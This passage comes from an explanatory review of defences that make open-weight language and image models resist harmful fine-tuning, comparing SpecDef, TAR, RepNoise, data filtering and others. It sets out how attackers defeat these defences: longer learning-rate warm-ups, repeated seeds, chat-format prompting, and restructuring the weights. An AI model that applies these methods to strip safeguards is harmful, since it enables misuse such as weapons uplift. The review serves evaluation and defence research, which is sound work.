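Muon withstood larger values of α. At α = 1,000 none of its runs diverged, and at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ it reached 60% accuracy in an average of 140 steps, compared with 316 on the undefended model. At α = 10,000 some runs at its lowest learning rate still did not diverge. At α = 100,000 all runs diverged, after reaching between 33% and 40% accuracy.

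Rosati and colleagues attribute the failures to errors in the curvature estimates and to third-derivative effects, where the curvature changes as the weights move. The geometry of SpecDef probably contributes too. In the two-weight example, the steep direction is almost exactly b, so an optimiser with a separate step size for each weight could compensate for it. The singular vectors of a large matrix mix thousands of weights, so adjusting the step size for each weight can't isolate the steep directions. Muon works on whole matrices, which may be why it performs better.

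### Black pictures

For image generation, Rosati and colleagues repeated IMMA's test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, starting from a version trained not to produce nudity. The attacker fine-tuned it with LoRA on 50 explicit pictures for 50 epochs. The researchers then checked 205 generated pictures for nudity.

| Model | Pictures with nudity, out of 205 |
|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 205 |
| Nudity erased, before the attack | 32 |
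| Nudity erased, after the attack | 119 |
| With IMMA, after the attack | 62 |
| With SpecDef (α = 10,000), after the attack | 0 |

The figures after the attack are averages over three seeds. SpecDef's zero is lower than the 32 pictures containing nudity that the erased model produced before the attack. If the attack had only failed to teach the model anything, that number would have stayed about the same, so fine-tuning must have changed the pictures in some other way. In a companion test, where the attacker tried to restore an erased Van Gogh style, the models with the strongest SpecDef settings produced only black images. The same effect could explain the zero here, since black images contain no nudity.

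That still counts as a success by the standard of the language-model tests, which treat a broken model as a win for the defender. But it makes the comparison with IMMA uneven, because IMMA is designed to block one concept while leaving the model open to other training. A model that produces black images after fine-tuning may do so regardless of what the training images show. IMMA was also tested against a stronger attack here than in its original evaluation. Without IMMA, the attacked model in this test produced only 10% less nudity than the original Stable Diffusion, compared with 60% less in the original evaluation.

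The number of layers rewritten mattered as much as the multiplier. With α = 10,000 in five randomly chosen layers, an average of 83 pictures contained nudity, and it took 25 layers to reach zero. With α = 1,000, reaching zero required rewriting all 48 cross-attention matrices. With α = 100, there was no protection, and with five layers the detector found more nudity than after the attack on the unprotected model.

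### A lock on every kind of fine-tuning

SpecDef's construction isn't specific to harmful tasks, so it doesn't meet the selective definition of immunisation, which also requires protecting the primary task. In the model f = abx₁ + cx₂, the weight c would train equally slowly whether it belonged to a legitimate task or a harmful one.

SpecDef doesn't work on linear probes, the case that Zheng and colleagues analyse. A linear probe has no weight matrix between two trained layers, so the theorem about blocks doesn't apply. SpecDef also leaves the features that enter the final layer unchanged, so the Hessians of the harmful and primary probes don't change and the relative immunisation ratio is exactly 1.

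In a 2025 workshop version, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues present the lack of selectivity as the purpose. They describe a global lock that makes training too slow and unstable to succeed on any downstream task. They compare it with digital rights management, the technical locks that publishers put on music and films, and with the laws against breaking those locks. By this analogy, a lock could be useful for governance even if experts know how to open it.

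The advantage of a general lock is that it doesn't depend on a sample of harmful data that may differ from the attacker's. But it also prevents developers from adapting the model to their own work, which is one of the main reasons for releasing weights.

SpecDef may cause problems even for people who never train the model. Many users quantise open-weight models, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Rosati and colleagues tried quantisation as an attack on SpecDef and found that it failed because it immediately destroyed numerical stability. An honest user who quantised the model would presumably get the same broken result.

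In the later paper, Rosati and colleagues say that blocking all training is a limitation. They propose that future methods tie particular singular values to particular kinds of data, and they cite work by Zheng and colleagues as a possible way to do this. No such version of SpecDef exists yet.

### The limit on convergence-rate control

In the second half of the paper, Rosati and colleagues prove that an informed attacker can get around their method and restore fast training. The resources this takes grow linearly with the size of the model being trained. The attacker has to train a larger model but doesn't need to repeat the original pre-training.

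The defender gains little by choosing a bigger multiplier, because the amount the attacker has to add grows only with the multiplier's logarithm. Squaring the multiplier, from a million to a trillion, roughly doubles that amount.

They measured the resources needed to undo SpecDef on SmolLM2-360M with every layer rewritten. Before SpecDef was applied, ten steps of fine-tuning were enough to make over 70% of the model's answers harmful. Undoing a multiplier of 100,000 required a model about four times the size of the rewritten one. For a million the factor was about six, and for ten million about ten. The size grows faster than the logarithm of the multiplier, and they point out that moderately large singular values in many layers multiply together. In the most demanding case, memory rose only from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. A single consumer graphics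 card could handle that, but the same proportional increases would be much harder to handle with a model of 20 billion parameters or more.

The theorem that only the weight matrices can raise the top curvature without limit assumes that the training inputs are bounded and that activation functions and similar components don't amplify their inputs or have large first or second derivatives. These assumptions are reasonable for ordinary networks. The next theorem, on how much work reversal takes, assumes that the defender enlarges the largest singular values of those matrices. The proofs cover feed-forward networks, and extending them to other common architectures requires further technical conditions.

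Rosati and colleagues conclude from this that the limit applies to any open-weight defence that tries to maximise the time harmful training takes. They say that methods which flatten the loss are even easier to defeat. Their conclusion about the limit is broader than the theorems, and also depends on their earlier arguments that distance and bad local minima are of little use to a defender. Those arguments draw on findings from other work.

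Some defences slow training without raising the top curvature. One is shrinking a feature, which the theorem on unbounded curvature doesn't cover, although an attacker can reverse this too. Methods that remove information from the model, or leave the attacker with a broken one, are even further outside the proof's scope, because their effect doesn't depend only on the speed of convergence.

Sakamoto and colleagues argue that some defences exploit a symmetry of the weights, where different weights give the same function, and that an attacker who inspects the model can detect and reverse the known ones with negligible effort. They list both SpecDef papers among the methods with this weakness. Rosati and colleagues concede that SpecDef isn't secure against someone who recognises its changes to the model, which they did not try to disguise. The linear overhead that Rosati and colleagues report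 is therefore best read as enough to defeat the whole class of methods, not as the minimum needed to break SpecDef.

### Accidents and determined attackers

Rosati and colleagues recommend convergence-rate control only for safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence. For example, a developer might accidentally remove a model's refusals while fine-tuning it on harmless data, or reinforcement learning might reward unsafe behaviour that nobody intended. They consider the approach ruled out for security, where someone is trying to defeat the defence. It might deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a state that wants help with weapons.

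The safety case for SpecDef is weaker than it sounds as long as the method blocks all fine-tuning, not just harmful fine-tuning. A developer who fine-tunes a SpecDef model won't accidentally remove its refusals, but won't get a working fine-tuned model either. The method suits a company that wants people to run its model but not adapt it, and it can only help if the model's users accept that restriction.

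For stronger guarantees, Rosati and colleagues look to methods that don't depend on convergence speed, such as hardware that checks what software is running, or encryption that permits only certain computations. Sakamoto and colleagues propose such a method, DLR-Lock, which makes each training step use more computing resources. It replaces every feed-forward block in a language model with a much deeper stack of narrow layers that gives nearly the same output. Running the model requires only the current layer's activations, but ordinary training must store every layer's, so its memory use grows with depth.

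They report that the attacks they designed against DLR-Lock, tested on Qwen3 models and models they trained themselves, didn't make fine-tuning easy again. Like Rosati and colleagues, they exclude attackers who have the resources for distillation. DLR-Lock also doesn't distinguish between users, so a hospital adapting the model to its own records would face the same added difficulty as an attacker.

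## How resistance is measured, and how the defences compare

When TAR's designers attacked their own biosecurity model, accuracy on the WMDP questions averaged 35% after 500 steps. In a 2026 test by Rosati and colleagues, an attacker raised a TAR model's accuracy to 64% in an average of 66 steps. Both results can be correct, because the two teams trained on different data with different settings. Papers on immunisation also report different quantities, so nobody can rank the defences by their headline figures.

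### What each measure leaves out

κ and RIR don't require an attack. A defender computes them from the released weights and a sample of harmful inputs, without having to guess the attacker's learning rate or training time. For the same reason, they can't reveal which learning rate breaks a defence. RIR scores for different pairs of tasks aren't comparable either, because κ(M) limits how high each pair can go. An RIR of 16 is the best possible result for some pairs and a poor one for others.

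Zheng and colleagues tracked the distance to the optimum for house prices. This measure comes from an actual training run, but it depends on how the features are scaled. Shrinking one feature tenfold multiplies its contribution to the squared distance by a hundred, even though the attacker still has to learn the same predictions. A deep network also has no single optimum to measure from.

The harmful score after a fixed number of steps is closer to what the attacker cares about, but it covers only one point in training. BECON's score rose from 1% after five epochs to 27% after 20. Researchers also calculate the score in different ways. In the original RepNoise tests, they averaged a classifier's outputs, while in the 2026 tests they counted the replies that the classifier rated above 0.6. Ten replies rated 0.55 each would score 0.55 by the first method and zero by the second.

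Counting the steps to a chosen threshold comes closest to measuring the attacker's extra work, but the work in each step depends on how many examples it uses. Rosati and colleagues used six examples per step in 2026, whereas several of TAR's original test attacks used 32 or 64. If an attack never reaches the threshold, the count gives only a lower limit on the steps needed.

WMDP-Bio, the biosecurity part of WMDP, has only multiple-choice questions, so a model's score may understate its knowledge. The score may also improve because the model has learned how such questions are usually written, without learning more biology.

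### One attack at five learning rates

The attacker chooses the fine-tuning settings, as Nguyen and colleagues stress, so a defence should be judged by its result at the learning rate that works best for the attacker.

Rosati and colleagues tested ten earlier defences at the same five rates they used for SpecDef. They downloaded models that other researchers had already trained, so they could not have weakened a defence by reproducing it badly. They also used the same relearning attack, which ran for at most 510 steps (three passes over the training questions) and stopped early once accuracy passed 60%.

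The table gives the average number of steps, with final accuracy in brackets, for nine of the defences at four of the rates. RR (representation rerouting) redirects a model's activations on harmful text. NPO is negative preference optimisation, SimNPO is a simplified version, and NPO-SAM adds training that flattens the loss around the released weights.

| Defence | Accuracy before attack | Rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
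|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 (60.7%) | 30 (65.1%) | 20 (62.9%) | 10 (60.9%) |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 (60.7%) | 33 (63.5%) | 23 (62.1%) | 20 (67.1%) |
| RR | 25.1% | 300 (59.5%) | 33 (60.9%) | 23 (61.0%) | 23 (64.3%) |
| RMU | 25.9% | 510 (55.8%) | 40 (62.5%) | 30 (63.4%) | 23 (65.1%) |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 510 (46.8%) | 40 (62.9%) | 30 (62.7%) | 33 (65.0%) |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | 510 (49.9%) | 63 (60.7%) | 40 (62.9%) | 30 (61.8%) |
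| NPO | 28.2% | 510 (50.6%) | 66 (61.3%) | 40 (61.6%) | 46 (63.1%) |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | 510 (45.6%) | 73 (60.5%) | 43 (62.6%) | 63 (65.1%) |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | 510 (44.4%) | 223 (57.4%) | 70 (61.6%) | 50 (62.4%) |
| TAR | 29.0% | 510 (30.7%) | 126 (60.9%) | 66 (63.8%) | 66 (61.8%) |

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, TAR looks very strong, because accuracy rises by less than two points after 510 steps, which is within the sampling error of a 255-question test. At 10⁻⁵, accuracy exceeds 60% after training on about 400 questions, less than half the training set. An attacker who doesn't know which rate to use could try all five rates in fewer than 850 steps.

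Seven of the nine defences kept accuracy below 60% at the lowest rate, but that threshold makes some of them look more effective than they were, because the undefended model scored only 48.2% before any training. The RMU, NPO and SimNPO models all ended above 48.2%, so by this measure the attacker had already recovered everything the defence had suppressed. Only the TAR model stayed close to its starting score.

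A low score at release does not reliably predict resistance. ELM started with the lowest accuracy in the table and was among the fastest to lose its protection. At 10⁻⁵ it delayed the attacker by about three steps compared with no defence, while TAR multiplied the number of steps by 3.3 and RepNoise by 1.5. These ratios are approximate because accuracy was apparently checked only every ten steps. The paper's main text and appendix also give different versions of Llama 3 as the base model.

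The averages also hide differences between runs, which matter because an attacker would keep the fastest one. GradDiff's average of 223 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁶ has a standard deviation of 248. Those figures fit two runs that succeeded after about 80 steps and one that was still below 60% after 510. Another table in the paper, apparently for the same model and attack, gives an average of 126 steps.

Most of these attacks succeeded before training had reached its full learning rate. The protocol raises the rate gradually over the first 51 steps (10% of the total), a phase called warm-up. At a nominal rate of 10⁻⁵, RepNoise's model passed 60% after 30 steps, when the actual rate was about 0.6 × 10⁻⁵.

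Rosati and colleagues ran a similar sweep in which the attacker trained on harmful answers from BeaverTails and stopped when 60% of replies were harmful. In this sweep, RepNoise did better than TAR.

| Learning rate | No defence | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 293 steps | 10% harmful after 2,597 | 58% harmful after 2,597 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 96 | 216 | 103 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 63 | 130 | 76 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 63 | 46 |

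RepNoise roughly doubled the number of steps at the middle rates, while TAR added little. The comparison with the undefended model is inexact, because that model is Llama-3.1-8B and the official RepNoise model derives from Llama-2. The paper also describes one pass over 6,000 examples in batches of six, which would take 1,000 steps, but it reports 2,597 without explaining the difference. Even so, the two sweeps show that a defence can be relatively good against one kind of harmful training and nearly useless against another.

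### Repeating the same attack

Results can vary even when the learning rate is fixed. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) repeated attacks that RepNoise and TAR had reportedly withstood. It used the officially released models and allowed only fine-tuning, as the original papers did.

RepNoise's original code used the training examples in the same order every time, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack with five random seeds. At learning rates of 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵, the most harmful of the five models was about as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack. With shuffling off, they reproduced the original results, so the published figures were accurate but came from a favourable order.

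They also repeated three of TAR's original attacks five times each. The original paper had reported that two failed completely and the third reached about 45% on WMDP-Bio. In the new runs, each attack's best result was above 60%.

If an attack works one time in five, a single test will miss it 80% of the time, but an attacker who tries it five times has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. The 2026 sweep usually used three runs, and three failures can't rule out a success rate as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. An evaluator should therefore report the attacker's best run as well as the average.

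The attacks also became more reliable against both defences when Qi and colleagues replaced the original papers' training code with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face, keeping the same learning rates and datasets. The two versions differed in small ways that a description of an attack might easily omit, including which tokens counted towards the loss.

### Why a longer warm-up defeated TAR

Qi and colleagues looked at why some attacks on TAR failed. In those runs, the gradients were extremely large at the start and the loss jumped within a few steps. They suspect that the first updates were so large that they damaged the model. If so, TAR protects the model by making the start of training unstable, and an attacker can avoid this by making the first updates smaller.

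They tested the idea by extending the warm-up from 30 to 100 steps and gradually lowering the learning rate afterwards. The jump largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly towards zero, and the attack succeeded consistently. An attacker could make these changes without knowing how TAR works, since both settings are common in ordinary fine-tuning.

This explanation also distinguishes TAR from a plateau, where the gradient is small and the attacker wants larger steps. At TAR's starting point, the gradient is large and the attacker needs smaller steps, but only for a while. A condition number measured at release could be high in both cases, and it would not show that TAR's difficulty is temporary.

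Training on the text that TAR was supposed to preserve also restored much of the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio. The attacker didn't have to supply the suppressed material, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the weights.

### What a single benchmark missed

An earlier version of the TAR model could reveal this knowledge without any fine-tuning. With the standard question format, it scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's chat format, the model usually wrote free text instead of a letter. GPT-4o and human readers worked out which option each answer supported, and accuracy rose above 45%.

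The revised TAR model didn't have this weakness, but it often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 such questions, such as what microbiology is, and measured the fluency of the answers by their perplexity under a separate model, GPT-2. Perplexity was 3.8 for the original model and 16.4 for the revised TAR model.

Tests on a wider set of benchmarks showed more damage. The score on MMLU, the main measure of general knowledge in TAR's own evaluation, fell from 65.7% to 55.0% in these tests. Scores fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school maths and from 54.7% to 21.1% on a programming test. MMLU's multiple-choice format hid much of this damage, because a model can still pick the right answer reasonably often when it can no longer write out a solution.

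The model also fulfilled more harmful requests, with the share rising from 22.2% to 32.2% on one set and from 4.3% to 18.8% on another. TAR's biosecurity version was designed to suppress knowledge, not to strengthen refusals, but a developer who checked only WMDP-Bio would have missed this change.

Qi and colleagues advise researchers to state exactly which attacks a defence is meant to resist, test it thoroughly against those attacks, and limit their claims to them. They compare this with the certification of safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and buyers know that it may not survive an hour. They add that a defence against accidental loss of safeguards can still be worthwhile, as long as its developers don't present it as protection against a determined attacker.

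*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that tests of harmful fine-tuning alone are incomplete, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations without training it and with far fewer resources.

### How to score a broken model

When harmful training breaks a model, the attacker has failed in that run, but the usual measures can't show that the model is broken. Nonsense counts as harmless in a harmful score, so a broken model looks the same as one that refuses. On WMDP-Bio, a broken model scores about 25%, the same as a working model that knows nothing about the subject. Telling these outcomes apart takes a separate test of the model's ability.

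The SEAM paper uses such a test, but the result depends on its cut-offs of 10 for harmfulness and 30% for general ability. A model that scores 9.5 for harmfulness counts as protected and one that scores 10.5 doesn't, although users would hardly notice the difference.

Rosati and colleagues measure perplexity on 100 passages from Wikipedia and count a doubling as a success for the defence. When perplexity doubles, the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token halves, for example from one in eight to one in sixteen. That is a serious loss, but the model may still be useful to the attacker. Training on short answers to harmful questions could make a model worse at predicting encyclopaedia articles while it still answers those questions fluently.

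Stopping at this point also assumes that the model won't recover. Rosati and colleagues argue that further training would only degrade it more. That may be true of SpecDef at high multipliers, but the TAR experiments give some reason for caution, because attack settings that could cause a sharp early jump in the loss also produced successful runs. Training some broken models for longer would settle the question for each defence.

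An evaluator should check whether the model at any saved step is both harmful and capable, and should also try to repair damaged models by training them on ordinary text.

### Four conditions for immunisation

A defence can resist every attack by making the model useless. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) sets four conditions to exclude such defences: resistance (harm stays below a chosen level within the attacker's budget), stability (harmless abilities remain intact), generalisation (resistance extends to unseen harmful examples) and trainability (harmless fine-tuning still works).

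The table applies these conditions to the main methods intended for released weights. It leaves out Booster and CTRAP, which were designed for fine-tuning services.

| Method | Resistance | Stability | Generalisation | Trainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA | Weak: an erased painting style returned within 10 epochs | Weak: recognition of other objects fell from 71% to 49% | Partial: held for new pictures of the same object | Mostly kept |
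| Condition-number method of Zheng and colleagues | Slower linear probes; no tests of full fine-tuning | Mixed: ResNet18 lost 3 to 6 points, ViT gained about 1 | No separate test | Better conditioning, but only for the primary task |
| TAR | Weak: failed at four of five learning rates | Weak: large losses in maths and programming | Weak: training on text it should preserve restored knowledge | Partial: the model still learned economics |
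| RepNoise | Weak: failed when researchers repeated attacks | Good | Partial: failed on a different set of harmful questions | Good, but harmless training weakened the defence |
| BECON | Partial: held for short attacks at low rates | Mostly good | Good in a fine-tuning service | Mostly good, with a small loss in maths |
| SEAM | Good in its main 250-step tests | Good on Llama-2-7B, weaker on Llama-3.1-8B | Partial: narrowly missed its own limit on new kinds of harm | Good |
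| SpecDef | Good at high multipliers, until an attacker restructures the model | Good | Good: it doesn't rely on harmful examples | None |

The entries under resistance come from attacks of very different strength, so SEAM's "good" and TAR's "weak" don't prove that SEAM is the better defence. A defence can also look strong because few people have tried to break it. Outside researchers have repeatedly attacked TAR and RepNoise because the designers released their models. Rosati and colleagues left SEAM and CTRAP out of their 2026 sweep, partly because they could find no public models to test.

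Generalisation trades off against trainability, and SpecDef gives up trainability to generalise. A selective defence has to infer the boundary between harmful and harmless training from a limited sample, and an attacker can look for harmful examples that fall on the harmless side.

The conditions also leave the evaluator to decide how much harm is acceptable, how many training steps to assume an attacker can run, and how much ability an immunised model may lose. Two evaluators could therefore agree on all the measurements in the table and still disagree about which models pass.

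### Filtering the training data

Most of these defences try to obstruct or remove something the model has already learned. Data filtering instead removes the relevant text before pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model acquires most of its knowledge. An attacker must then teach the model that knowledge from scratch, which requires suitable data as well as computing time.

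*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests this approach by filtering out text about biology that could be misused. The resulting models scored low on questions about the subject but kept their general abilities. They resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which took part in the work, describes filtering as potentially more than ten times as effective against such attacks as defences added after training.

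The 2026 sweep gives a less favourable result. The most strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* scored 40.8% before the attack. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, it reached only 47.6% after 510 steps, while all the other earlier defences in the table had failed within 70. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, however, it passed 60% after an average of 126 steps, which is about twice as many as TAR needed rather than ten times as many. The sweep has no results for lower rates because the unfiltered version of the model didn't learn at them.

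The attacks differ so much that the 126-step result doesn't necessarily contradict the 10,000-step one. The 10,000-step attack used about 30,000 tokens per step. The attacker in the 2026 sweep saw only about 750 multiple-choice questions before passing 60%, and the test questions were of the same kind. So few questions can hardly contain all the biology that the filter removed. The model may have learned to use clues in the wording or to apply related knowledge that the filter left in place. Its initial score of 40.8%, well above guessing, also supports this explanation. A test that required written answers would help show how much knowledge the attacker had restored.

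Filtering can leave much of a model's harmful knowledge in place. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This cut the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, while leaving beneficial abilities intact. For example, if guessing gave 25% and an unfiltered model scored 40%, the filtered model would score about 35%. The test measures what the model knows at release, not how easily someone could teach it what was removed.

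Filtering also can't protect an existing model unless the developer repeats pre-training. A filtered model can still use the missing information if somebody supplies it in the prompt or through a search tool. Filtering is better at withholding specialised knowledge than at preventing behaviour such as abuse or fraud, which requires little beyond ordinary fluency.

### Testing how capable an attacked model can become

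Measures of resistance show how much work an attack takes. A developer also needs to know how dangerous the model could become if the attack succeeds. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025) found no public evidence that leading developers of open-weight models were rigorously testing for this risk.

The following month, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) described such a test for gpt-oss. The researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, on relevant tasks where the model could browse the web. For cybersecurity, the model practised on hacking competitions in which it had to find hidden pieces of text.

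The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a later version of the paper. An internal OpenAI safety group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the company's "High" capability level in either area. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the method but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

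The researchers wanted the training to succeed, and they measured the level of dangerous capability gpt-oss reached. They didn't measure how long training took or how much a defence slowed it, so their result doesn't show that gpt-oss resists fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues found that as few as 70 LoRA steps could undo the refusals of the smaller gpt-oss-20b. A model can therefore have almost no resistance and still fall below a developer's danger threshold, because it has little dangerous ability for an attacker to release.

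The reassurance applies only to the model tested and to what its testers could achieve at the time. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) reported that several open-weight models were about as capable as frontier models and that removing their safeguards was easy and cheap. The same low resistance carries a greater risk in a more capable model, so developers need to repeat the capability test with each release and whenever better fine-tuning methods or tools appear.
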